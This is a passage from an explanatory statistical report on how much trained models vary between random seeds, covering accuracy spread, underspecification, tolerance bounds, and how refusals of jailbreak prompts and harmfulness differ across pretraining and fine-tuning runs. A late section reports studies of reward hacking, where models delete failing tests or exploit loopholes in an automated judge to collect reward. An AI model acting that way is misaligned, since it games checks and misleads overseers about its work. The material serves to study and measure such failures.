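| ARC-C (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.87 | 1.43 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 4.1% | 0.52 | 0.55 |
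| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.75 | 2.53 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.04 | 4.09 |

Madaan and colleagues conclude that the spread between seeds is generally well below the 95% confidence interval for a single model. However, they compare one standard deviation with a margin of about two standard errors, which makes the spread look smaller than it is. When one standard deviation is compared with one standard error, the spread is still smaller on most benchmarks, but it is about equal on GSM8K and larger on MMLU.

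These models still scored at about chance level on MMLU, which offers four options per question. Madaan and colleagues also tested the same ten models on the same questions in a format where the model rates the text of each answer instead of picking a letter. The mean score rose to 37.5%, and the standard deviation fell by three quarters, to 0.12 points. Between-run variance therefore depends on both the training recipe and the test.

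Independent errors of the kind that Jordan found can't produce a spread larger than the standard error in the last column. On most of these benchmarks, noise from the finite test set could account for the whole spread, though the published summary does not separate this noise from real differences between runs. The spread on MMLU exceeds the standard error, which may reflect real differences. But ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the 95% interval for MMLU is about 0.34 to 0.89 points, which includes the standard error of 0.37.

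Ten runs are enough for a rough tolerance bound. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the tolerance factor is 2.355. With 95% confidence, at least 90% of runs would then score 69.8% or more on HellaSwag and 7.8% or more on HumanEval. Both bounds apply only to runs with the same data order, tested on the same questions.

The recipe behind these figures is fairly stable. But for models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, Allen-Zhu (2025) reports in *Physics of Language Models* that different starting weights or data shuffling can change accuracy by 2 to 4 points. He warns that gains of around 2 points at this scale are often due to chance. Researchers commonly compare new architectures in runs of this size, so some published improvements may be differences between seeds. These changes are also much larger than HellaSwag's 0.12 points, so one figure for "seed noise"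 can't serve for every model and benchmark.

The largest public collection of repeat runs covers even smaller models. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, until they had ten runs of each size. The seeds changed both the starting weights and how the software packed documents into batches. An earlier collection, MultiBERTs, had 25 runs, all of the smaller BERT model.

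Accuracy was largely consistent among runs of the same size, but individual answers were less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa settled at around 0.5, which means that two models would give the same answer to about 62% of questions on a test with four equally popular options.

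Two of the 50 runs, both among the ten largest models, were outliers in accuracy. A run counted as an outlier if its score was more than two standard deviations from the average for its model size, which is a crude rule. But these two runs were also the only ones in which the prediction error suddenly jumped during training, so they probably did go wrong. Two bad runs in ten give an exact 95% upper bound of 51% on the share of bad runs from that recipe. They are also a reason to doubt that scores are normally distributed, since scores from a recipe that usually works and occasionally fails don't follow a bell curve.

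Scores for gender bias also varied a lot. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the bias tests are unreliable, partly because some have few questions, and that the models' actual bias varies less than their scores. Jordan's subtraction could help check this by estimating how much of the spread comes from having few questions.

Models with similar scores can have learned different things. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models that differed only in their seeds and averaged their predictions. With a small training set of 200 million tokens, the average of three models of 300 million weights predicted new text better than the estimated limit for a single model of unlimited size. Averaging identical models would have changed nothing, so the gain shows that the models differed. Varying only the data order or only the starting weights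 gave most of the effect, as in Jordan's experiments. The runs were nevertheless similar in overall quality, and estimates of such limits varied by at most 0.02 (in units of prediction error) across three seeds.

### Fine-tuning with new seeds

Fine-tuning is cheaper to repeat, and its results can vary much more. In August 2026, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, reported on an attempt to teach several open models to reason in Greek. For weeks they compared datasets and training schedules by their scores on 1,000 questions. Then they trained one configuration of a model with 36 billion weights three times, changing only the seed:

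| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 56.2% | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7% | 35.6% | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4% | 54.0% | 3% |

The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or settings they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. They estimated the test's sampling error at ±3.4 points and the variation from training at roughly twice that. If ±3.4 is the usual 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation of 4.4 points among seeds is about two and a half times as large.

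Kirouane and Petrocheilos acknowledge that three runs are very few. The 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. A tolerance bound calculated from these runs would be almost useless. With the factor of 6.158 for three observations, the bound would be that at least 90% of runs score 47% or more, although the worst observed run scored 69%. Detecting the largest effect in the study, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 seeds per configuration, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would have taken about 40.

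The same three runs barely differed in other behaviour. All of them reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, but the rate of failure to finish with the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. A developer who had checked only the language and length of the reasoning would have judged the recipe very stable.

Smaller studies also find that the spread depends on the task and the method. One of them, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), uses five seeds on two standard collections of language tasks. It reports variances of 12.83 for COPA and 12.21 for MultiRC, a reading test, which correspond to standard deviations of about 3.6 and 3.5 points. COPA has only 100 questions in the version that Madaan and colleagues used, and with so few, test noise alone could produce a spread of that size.

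*Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) compares ART, a new method that trains an image to accompany the prompt, with two established ways of adapting the same small model. On bAbI, a set of simple reasoning questions, ART's scores ranged from 68.4% to 83.2% across three seeds, while scores for each established method stayed within 1.6 points of each other. Most of ART's results on other models and tasks varied less, so its spread on bAbI is a poor guide to its spread elsewhere.

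### Many models that fit equally well

Training runs may score alike because the models are alike, or because the test doesn't measure how they differ. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) studies the second possibility in image recognition, medicine and language processing.

Their argument starts from the usual way of checking a model. A recipe takes training data from some distribution $P$ and returns a model $f$. The developer tests $f$ on fresh examples drawn at random from the same distribution. This estimates the model's risk, its average error on such data:

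$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\left[\ell(f(X), Y)\right]$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the prediction $f(X)$ is from the correct answer $Y$. Usually many different models have a risk close to the lowest achievable. D'Amour and colleagues call the set of these models $\mathcal{F}^*$. The ordinary test measures only risk, so it gives no grounds for preferring one member of the set to another, and the seed or some other arbitrary choice decides which one a run returns. A recipe in this condition is underspecified.

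Suppose a model predicts a quantity $y$ from two measurements as $ax_1 + bx_2$, and $x_1 = x_2 = y$ in all the training data. Any weights with $a + b = 1$ then predict perfectly on that data. One seed might give $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, and another $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$. An ordinary test can't separate these models, even with a million examples, because $x_1$ equals $x_2$ in every example.

If the second instrument breaks and always reads zero while $x_1$ still equals $y$, the first model's predictions will be 10% too low and the second's will be 80% too low. The training data contained no information about which instrument to rely on, so the seed determined how much each model relied on each one.

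ART is a visible example of the same thing. On GSM8K, its three seeds scored within three points of each other but produced quite different trained images. Any two of these images were further apart in pixel values than either was from the starting image.

Under underspecification, some of the best-scoring models are sound, but the recipe may return one that isn't. This differs from a plain mismatch between training and use, where the best-scoring model is itself flawed. As an example of such a mismatch, D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The ink did help predict the diagnosis in the training data, so the best-scoring model would use it, and every seed would tend to produce the same flaw.

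Repeat runs can show the difference. On a changed set of inputs, the failure rate of run $i$ can be written as

$$r_i' = \mu' + b_i'$$

where $\mu'$ is the average over runs and $b_i'$ is the run's own shift on those inputs. A mismatch raises $\mu'$ for every run. Underspecification increases the variance of $b_i'$. Both can happen at once, and a single run can't separate them.

D'Amour and colleagues look for underspecification by training several models with the same recipe, changing only something that should not matter, such as the random seed. They confirm that the models score nearly the same on ordinary test data, then give every model a stress test and examine the spread of the results as well as the average. The stress tests take three forms. A stratified test compares results for different groups within the ordinary data, such as patients with different skin types. A shifted test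 uses inputs from another distribution, such as blurred photographs or scans from a different machine. A contrastive test alters one input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should.

### Stress tests in 2020 and since

D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet 50 times with different random seeds. The models averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on stress tests such as the pixelated images.

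The same pattern appeared in medical imaging. Models that grade eye disease from photographs of the retina scored similarly on the usual test, but their scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. A hospital with such a camera could therefore have ended up with one of the better or worse models, and could not have told which from the usual test.

The language experiments used BERT, with five pretraining runs and 20 fine-tunings of each. Because the resulting 100 models are grouped by pretraining run, the design can separate variation that arises in pretraining from variation that arises in fine-tuning. For a claim about the pretraining recipe, the unit of inference is the pretraining run, so the sample size is only five. Van der Wal and colleagues list a 2020 study by McCoy and colleagues among several in which slight changes in the randomness of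 fine-tuning led to substantially different outcomes.

These experiments are now history, and the models are tiny by current standards. Jordan's later work confirmed the main finding with far more runs. He trained another image classifier, ResNet-18, 1,000 times on ImageNet and used his subtraction to remove the noise from finite test sets:

| Test images | SD of true accuracy among runs (points) |
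|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary test | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, new images chosen to match | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet, images collected in a different way | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, artistic versions of the objects | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 0.257 |

Accuracy varied little between runs on test images similar to the training images, but several times as much on other test images. A run's accuracy on one test set also barely predicted its accuracy on another. R² was below 0.01 for nine of the ten pairs of test sets. The exception was ImageNet-R with ImageNet-Sketch, at 0.14, which Jordan suggests is because both contain many sketch-like images.

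For language models, later work supports a more limited conclusion. Ordinary benchmark scores were often stable across the ten runs of Madaan and colleagues and the 50 of van der Wal and colleagues, but neither study set out to compare ordinary inputs with deliberately shifted ones. A shifted input is also harder to define for a model trained on a large part of the web. The Greek fine-tuning runs at least show that one behaviour can be stable while another varies widely.

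### Whether Jordan and D'Amour conflict

Jordan's finding that most of the spread between seeds is noise is compatible with the claim that seeds produce importantly different models. Jordan found that no run is really much better than another on new images of the familiar kind. D'Amour and colleagues found that runs that do equally well on familiar images often differ in how well they do on unfamiliar ones.

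There would still be a conflict if the spread on pixelated images were itself noise from a finite test. The ImageNet test has 50,000 images. If errors were independent, the noise would be greatest if every image were a fair coin toss, and the standard deviation would then be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50{,}000}} = 0.22 \text{ percentage points}$$

The observed standard deviation of 2.4 points is more than ten times what independent errors would produce, so those errors explain less than 1% of the variance, and most of the difference between runs on pixelated images must be real. The studies also agree on ordinary images, where both found a standard deviation of about 0.1 points in the measured scores.

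They differ on how large the effect is. Jordan's largest figure for shifted images is 0.26 points, about a ninth of the spread on pixelated ones. The networks and the kinds of shift were different, so we shouldn't expect the same number. Jordan writes that he does not know why shifted images increase the variance. Without an explanation, nobody can calculate the spread on a new stress test from the spread on an old one.

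### Bounds outside the usual test

A small spread on the usual test is therefore no evidence of a small spread on other tests. With 50 runs, the tolerance factor for 90% of the population is about 1.65. If the ResNet-50 runs' scores are roughly normally distributed, the lower bound is less than 0.2 points below the average on ordinary images and about 4 points below it on pixelated ones. The margin from ordinary images would be 24 times too small for pixelated ones.

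Testing on more ordinary images would improve the estimate of $b_i$, the run's shift on ordinary inputs, but it would not correct the error, because $b_i$ barely helps predict $b_i'$. With an R² of 0.01, knowing a run's ordinary accuracy reduces the uncertainty about its shifted accuracy by half a per cent.

The developer has to test several runs for the behaviour the claim is about, using the kind of inputs it covers. For example, refusals of harmful requests have to be measured separately from other behaviour.

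Underspecification has one benefit. If many models score equally well on the ordinary test, a developer may be able to pick one that also passes the stress tests without giving up accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues suggest the same is true of choosing between recipes, and recommend methods that steer training towards models with the required behaviour. A run picked by its stress-test score needs a fresh test, like any selected model.

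### Claiming that one method beats another

Run-to-run variation also increases the evidence needed to say that one training method is better than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, November 2025) calculates by how much, using medical imaging as the example. It extends a framework by Christodoulou and colleagues, in which a claim is false if the method with the higher measured score is not actually better. Christodoulou and colleagues had estimated that the risk of a false claim exceeded 5% in 86% of papers on classifying medical images and in 53% of papers on segmentation, which means outlining an organ or a tumour.

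Those estimates counted only the chance selection of test cases. Sanchez and colleagues add the variation between seeds. For segmentation, the squared standard error of the difference between methods A and B becomes

$$SE^2 = \frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2 s_A s_B r}{n} + \delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations of the scores across test cases, $r$ is the correlation between the two methods' scores on the same case, and $n$ is the number of cases. The new terms $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the standard deviations across seeds. Only the first part of the formula shrinks as $n$ grows.

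Sanchez and colleagues use 0.197 for both $s_A$ and $s_B$, 0.67 for $r$, and 0.01, or one percentage point, for both $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$. Scores measure the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one, from 0 to 1. Putting these values into the formula gives the smallest lead that keeps the risk of a false claim below 5%:

| Test cases | Ignoring seeds | Seed SD of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
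| 100 | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.8 points | 2.5 points |
| Unlimited | 0 points | 2.3 points |

A one-point lead would have a 24% chance of being false even with unlimited test cases. Sanchez and colleagues conclude from their simulations that confident claims need differences of more than 3 points. For classification with fewer than 300 cases, the risk of a false lead was above 5% even when the lead was 6 points.

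These calculations assume one run of each method. Averaging over $k$ runs divides each $\delta^2$ by $k$, so with five runs per method and a known $\delta$, the 2.3 points in the last row would fall to about 1.0. A hospital choosing between two finished models can leave out the $\delta$ terms, because the run is then a fixed factor.

The one-point value for $\delta$ is uncertain and probably too high for large tests. It comes from studies that tested repeat runs on 16 to 188 cases and found standard deviations of 0.2 to 2.4 points. Jordan proved that the spread of scores on a finite test tends to overstate the spread in true performance, so the formula may count some of the test noise twice, once in the first term and again in $\delta$. Sanchez and colleagues also warn that their estimates may be too high for large tests. They expect seed variation in overall scores to shrink as tests grow,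 but think it could remain substantial within subgroups, such as patients in one age group or from one hospital.

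## Safety behaviour across repeat runs of language models

Most of the repeat runs described so far measured accuracy. An October 2026 study by Chang and colleagues suggests that repeating only post-training would miss most of the variation in refusals between runs, even though language models learn to refuse harmful requests mainly at that stage. A developer might otherwise repeat only post-training because it costs far less than pretraining.

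The study uses DataDecide, a public collection of language models pretrained on 25 text collections, called data recipes, that differ in their sources and filtering. For each recipe, DataDecide includes three pretraining runs of a model with a billion weights. Chang and colleagues gave each of these 75 models the same safety post-training twice, using two seeds that changed only the order of the training examples. They then sent the resulting 150 models 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get around safety training, and collected 20 answers to each prompt. Another language model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal.

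The layers of this design resemble those of a materials test:

| Layer in the study | Number | Counterpart in materials |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 25 | Material specification |
| Pretraining run | 3 per recipe | Batch |
| Safety post-training | 2 per pretraining run | Panel |
| Answer | 20 per prompt | Specimen |

Because each run has two post-trainings, the analysis can separate variation due to pretraining from variation due to post-training. A design with one post-training per run would have mixed the two, as the handbook's two-level model does with batches and panels.

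### Comparing refusal profiles

Each model's refusal profile is a list of its non-refusal rates on 3,212 prompts, one rate per prompt. If two models' profiles correlate strongly, the models tend to fail on the same prompts.

Even two identical models would not correlate perfectly, because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of each rate. If a model fails on a prompt half the time, its measured rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Chang and colleagues remove this noise with a correction that Charles Spearman published in 1904. They split each model's answers into odd- and even-numbered ones and calculate a profile from each half. If the two halves correlate at $h$, the reliability of the full profile is

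$$\rho = \frac{2h}{1+h}$$

This formula allows for the full profile having twice as many answers as each half. The correlation $r$ between models A and B then becomes

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_A\,\rho_B}}$$

For one recipe studied in more detail, the reliabilities were around 0.945. Two post-trainings of one pretraining run had an average raw correlation of 0.930, which the correction raises to 0.930/0.945, or 0.984. For two pretraining runs, the correction raises the average from 0.767 to about 0.81.

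The averages over all 25 recipes are almost the same. In the table's last column, a prompt "nearly always" breaks a model if at least 90% of the answers are non-refusals.

| What two models share | Corrected correlation | Chance that a prompt that nearly always breaks one also nearly always breaks the other |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
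| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. The least similar pair from the same pretraining run had a correlation of 0.966, which was higher than that of any pair from different runs.

The correlation of 0.779 between models trained on different data is high because all the models tend to refuse the plainest requests and fail on the strongest jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues removed this shared pattern by subtracting the average effect of each request and each jailbreak template, using 1,212 of the prompts, which combined 300 requests with 91 templates. The correlation was then 0.946 for models from the same pretraining run, 0.421 for models from different runs of the same recipe, and 0.365 for models from different recipes. Most of a model's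 particular weaknesses are therefore specific to its pretraining run.

Runs usually differ in degree. For two runs of the same recipe, only about 0.2% of prompts broke one model at least 90% of the time and the other at most 10% of the time.

### How often a model fails and on which prompts

The data recipe matters more for a model's average non-refusal rate. Chang and colleagues split the variance of this average among the 150 models:

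| Source | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12–70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16–59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11–37% |

The intervals are too wide to establish which source of variance is largest. When a second language model judged the answers, the shares changed to 23%, 49% and 28%. Chang and colleagues claim a ranking only for harmless prompts, where a refusal is a mistake. On those prompts, the pretraining run accounted for 72% of the variance and the recipe for 12%.

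The recipe can affect the average strongly and the correlation only weakly, because raising every prompt's failure rate by the same amount doesn't change the correlation. Suppose one model fails on three prompts 10%, 20% and 60% of the time, and another fails 20%, 30% and 70% of the time. Their failure rates correlate perfectly, although the second model's average is ten points higher. A third model with rates of 60%, 20% and 10% has the same average as the first but fails most often on a different prompt.

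The post-training seed has a similar effect. The next table divides the variation among models from a single recipe, using the study's variance estimates. The single-prompt column comes from a separate analysis of how well one model's profile represents its recipe.

| Source | Average non-refusal rate | Rates on single prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 62% | 67% |
| Post-training seed | 38% | 6% |
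| Chance in the sampled answers | Under 1% | 27% |

A new post-training seed makes a model refuse somewhat more or less often overall, but it hardly changes which prompts are hardest for it.

In percentage points, the average rate had a standard deviation of 2.7 among pretraining runs of a recipe and 2.1 among post-trainings of a run. A developer who repeated only the post-training would observe the 2.1. Models from the recipe actually vary by

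$$\sqrt{2.7^2 + 2.1^2} = 3.4 \text{ points}$$

This is the same mistake as cutting 18 specimens from one batch. Three pretraining runs would normally be too few to estimate the 2.7 reliably, but pooling 25 recipes with three runs each gives 50 degrees of freedom, if runs vary about equally in every recipe.

The variance formula for runs and prompts also applies to these figures, with post-trainings in place of prompts. It gives a standard error of 2.9 points for one pretraining run with four post-trainings, and 2.4 points for two pretraining runs with one post-training each. The second option is more precise but takes more compute, since a pretraining run took about 745 GPU hours and a post-training about 30. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 12 pretraining runs.

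With one model per recipe, the standard error is 3.4 points, about as large as the real differences between recipes. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, they ranked them in the opposite order from the six-model averages 23% of the time.

The right population depends on the claim. For a claim about how often models from a training recipe fail, the population is all the models that the recipe could produce, and the unit of inference is the pretraining run. Models from another recipe are a poor substitute because their average failure rate may be different.

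Results about which prompts cause failures in one model apply mainly to models built on the same pretraining run. A list of prompts that break a model stays useful if the developer repeats the post-training, but it becomes much less useful after a new pretraining run, even on identical data. The same is true of a ranking of attacks. The most effective of the 91 templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from one pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just a training recipe.

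Results for a few prompts generalise across models. Among 12 models trained with the same recipe, 4.7% of the prompts broke every model at least 90% of the time, and 6.7% broke no model more than 10% of the time.

### Pretraining again from the same seed

Chang and colleagues tested whether repeating a pretraining run with the same seed, which fixes the starting weights and data order, gives the same model. They repeated one of the DataDecide runs twice from its original seed and identical starting weights, then gave the original and both reruns the same safety post-training.

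The seed did not determine the result. Models built on these three same-seed runs correlated at 0.844 on average, close to the 0.814 for runs with different seeds and well below the 0.985 for two post-trainings of one run with this recipe.

The likely cause is the way graphics chips do arithmetic. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant figures, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics chips perform many calculations at once, and unless the software forces a fixed order, they may add the terms of some sums in a different order each time.

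In a separate test, Chang and colleagues started three runs with the same seed and compared their weights step by step. The weights differed by about 2.5 parts per million after the first step and by about 2% after 100 steps. Whether the runs used the same machine made little difference. By the end of a full run, the distance between the weights of a rerun and the original was 94% of the distance between runs with different seeds. The researchers suspect that one part of the calculation causes the divergence, but their test did not isolate it.

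The reruns predicted new text about as well as the original runs did, so they were not defective. The change of hardware doesn't explain the result either, because the two reruns used the same type of chip and still correlated with each other at only 0.851. Sharing only the starting weights or only the data order had no detectable effect.

It is uncertain whether sharing a seed makes any difference. The gap between 0.844 and 0.814 is larger than the choice of prompts would explain, but the comparison uses only one repeated seed and three original runs. On harmless prompts, the same-seed runs agreed less than the others (0.819 versus 0.851). For a bound on a recipe, a rerun with an old seed on similar hardware therefore counts as nearly a new draw from the population.

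Earlier work on image classifiers had found similar sensitivity. Chang and colleagues cite Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), who found that two otherwise identical runs on graphics chips diverged within 100 steps. They also cite Summers and Dinneen (2021), who found that changing a single bit of one starting weight produced about as much variation in final performance as any other source of randomness. Jordan later found much the same after multiplying one weight by 1.001. Chang and colleagues extend the finding to refusals by language models.

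Post-training was much more repeatable than pretraining. When Chang and colleagues repeated the post-training of 12 models with the same seeds, the old and new profiles had a corrected correlation of 0.9999, although the work was split differently among the chips. The weights still differed, but only about a quarter as much as when the post-training seed was changed. In this study, the seed therefore almost determined the result of post-training a given pretrained model, but it did not determine the result of pretraining. This is plausibly because post-training is shorter and changes the weights less, so small differences have less opportunity to grow.

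Some training runs can be repeated exactly. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a study of small reinforcement-learning experiments run on CPUs rather than GPUs, reports that repeating a run on the same machine with the same code gives bit-for-bit identical weights. An exact copy is useful for checking someone's work, but it adds nothing to an estimate of between-run variance because it is the same observation twice.

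### Small models and a judge that misses refusals

Chang and colleagues tested models with at most a billion weights, all from the DataDecide family and post-trained without reinforcement learning. The gap between models from the same pretraining run and models from different runs also appeared when they replaced the safety data with another public dataset, and in models with 150 million and 300 million weights.

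The gap shows no clear trend with model size. When the researchers counted non-refusals, it was 0.204 and 0.211 for the two smaller sizes and 0.171 for the largest. But when they counted harmful answers, the gap was smaller at 150 million weights than at a billion. Neither pattern is enough to predict the gap in models hundreds of times larger.

These models also failed far more often than a developer would accept. A well-defended model might have a non-refusal rate close to zero on almost every prompt, and the study does not show how much the rates of such a model vary between runs.

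The judge often labelled refusals as compliance. Its labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 52.8%, but a correction using human labels reduced this to 27.8%. A bound on the failure rate based on the judge's labels alone would therefore be much too high.

The judge's errors could also distort the correlations. Two models post-trained from the same run write very similar answers, so the judge may make the same mistake on both and make them look more alike than they are. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written each one. The gap in uncorrected correlation was 0.156 with their labels and 0.203 with the judge's. The 95% interval for the gap with the researchers' labels runs from 0.036 to 0.294, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

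### Harmfulness after fine-tuning with different seeds

A company that adapts someone else's model starts from one fixed pretraining run, so only the fine-tuning can vary. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much variation in fine-tuning changes safety. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two general-purpose sets of instructions and answers, using five random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. After each of five passes through the data, they tested the models on 440 unsafe requests and scored harmfulness as the share that a model fulfilled.

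Fine-tuning raised the score substantially in every combination, although the datasets were harmless. The size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fine-tuned for four passes scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

Some of this gap is sampling noise, because the models generated their answers at a temperature of 0.7. For independent answers to 440 requests, this noise would have a standard deviation of at most 2 points, and five scores would typically span less than 5 points. The observed gap was 9 points, so the seeds probably account for much of it. But this was the widest gap among many combinations, and the usual gap was smaller.

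On average, the Llama models were more harmful at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges for the two temperatures overlapped so much that a researcher who fine-tuned a model with only one seed might have found the opposite.

Other studies report smaller differences. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) used three seeds and found standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.5 points in the share of successful attacks. Even a spread of 2.5 points gives a loose bound when it comes from three runs. In one setting, attacks on a Llama model succeeded 41.0% of the time on average. With the tolerance factor for three observations, the bound for 90% of fine-tuning runs is

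$$41.0 + 6.158 \times 2.5 \approx 56\%$$

The spread also depends on the kind of error. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of several fine-tuning recipes on Qwen3-8B. The two seeds differed by at most 2.3 points on unsafe answers to harmful requests and by at most 8.0 points on refusals of harmless ones. A developer who checks only harmful requests could therefore miss the larger variation in refusals of harmless ones.

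Results from only two seeds can be misleading. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) reports 3, 9 and 18 failures on one behaviour test of 50 trials for three seeds of a very small Turkish model (151 million weights), all trained on identical data. Changing the seed also changed helpfulness scores about as much as changing the recipe did. The developers then adopted three seeds per round and stopped interpreting one-point differences.

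### Whether biases follow pretraining or fine-tuning

Chang and colleagues changed the order of the post-training examples, so the 19% share for post-training covers only the effect of their order. Using different examples could change refusals much more. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did use different examples in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, but they studied cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate.

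In one study, researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets. They used three seeds for each combination, which gave 12 models, and scored every model on 32 biases. If biases came mainly from the instruction data, models fine-tuned on the same data should have had similar scores. If they came mainly from pretraining, models with the same pretrained starting point should have been more alike.

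Itzhak and colleagues compared the two groupings using the silhouette score, which measures whether items are closer to their own group than to another. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Both are low, but random relabelling of the models rarely produced a score as high as 0.104. The researchers found the same pattern in publicly available models based on Llama 2 and Mistral.

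This is moderate evidence that biases depend more on pretraining than on fine-tuning. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as training data, so the experiment doesn't show which difference matters. The 12 models also come from only two pretraining runs, so they count as two observations for a claim about pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues had no repeat run of either recipe, so they could not tell whether the biases come from the recipe or the particular run.

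The fine-tuning seed had a smaller but not negligible effect. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than general knowledge scores did, and some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another.

Pretraining is not always the largest source of variation. Chang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zhong and colleagues in which, for the older BERT models, a new pretraining seed added less disagreement on task predictions than a new fine-tuning seed. This may be because BERT learns the task itself during fine-tuning. A developer therefore can't assume that the training stage that adds the most variation in jailbreak results also adds the most for another behaviour.

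### Reward hacking in some runs and not others

If the reward in reinforcement learning has a loophole, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. A model that finds a loophole uses it more often and collects more reward, so small early differences between runs can lead one model to exploit the loophole and another to do the task.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines cheating in programming, where a model can delete the test that exposes a bug instead of fixing the bug. Strong penalties for detected cheating reduced the share of passing solutions that relied on cheating from 82–91% to 1–5%.

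A claim about a training recipe has to count training runs, not solutions. Suppose seven of ten runs end in reward hacking and three stay honest. An average over the ten would describe hardly any of them, so the developer can count each run as a pass or a failure. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share of runs that end in reward hacking is 35% to 93%.

A training recipe can give similar results across seeds because every run fails. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), an automatic checker decided which answers earned a reward. During training, the share of test answers that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five seeds showed this pattern, so with 95% confidence, at least 55% of runs of that recipe would show it too.

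Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a way to predict the outcome before reinforcement learning begins. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge that gave the rewards. Judges sometimes accept meaningless answers as correct. For each type of meaningless answer, Lyu and colleagues measured how often the starting model produced it and how often the judge wrongly accepted it. Multiplying the two rates by the 256 answers in each training step gives the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers per step, or exposure:

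$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times P(\text{model produces it}) \times P(\text{judge accepts it})$$

The natural rates were too low for hacking to develop, so the researchers added meaningless answers to the fine-tuning data beforehand. Hacking then occurred in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems, and the model always exploited the type of answer with the highest exposure first. In the main experiments, no type with an exposure below 1.92 became established.

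Hacking occurred in all three seeds with one judge, but in only one of three with another. With the second judge, the highest exposure passed 1.92 only in the seed where hacking occurred. Each seed also had a different mix of planted answers, so the difference between runs was not purely an effect of the seed. The outcome followed a difference in the starting models that Lyu and colleagues had measured before the runs began, though it looked like luck from the seed numbers alone.

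## Which population fits which claim

Suppose a developer announces, based on the five-run example, that its model gives harmful answers to fewer than 2% of requests. The claim is sound if "its model" means run 3, whose upper bound is about 1.2%. The claim is unsound if the phrase means whatever model the recipe produces next, because the same tests give a bound of 3.8% for 90% of runs.

Most claims about trained models concern one of four things:

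| What the claim is about | Random factors | Fixed factors | Evidence that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| This released model | Prompts and sampled answers | The weights, and settings such as temperature | New prompts sent to the released weights |
| Any model the recipe would yield | Training runs, prompts and answers | The recipe, including its data and its rule for choosing a checkpoint | Several complete runs, each tested |
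| The developer's next version | Changes to the recipe, as well as runs, prompts and answers | Only what the developer commits to keeping | Tests of past versions, and reasons to expect a similar change this time |
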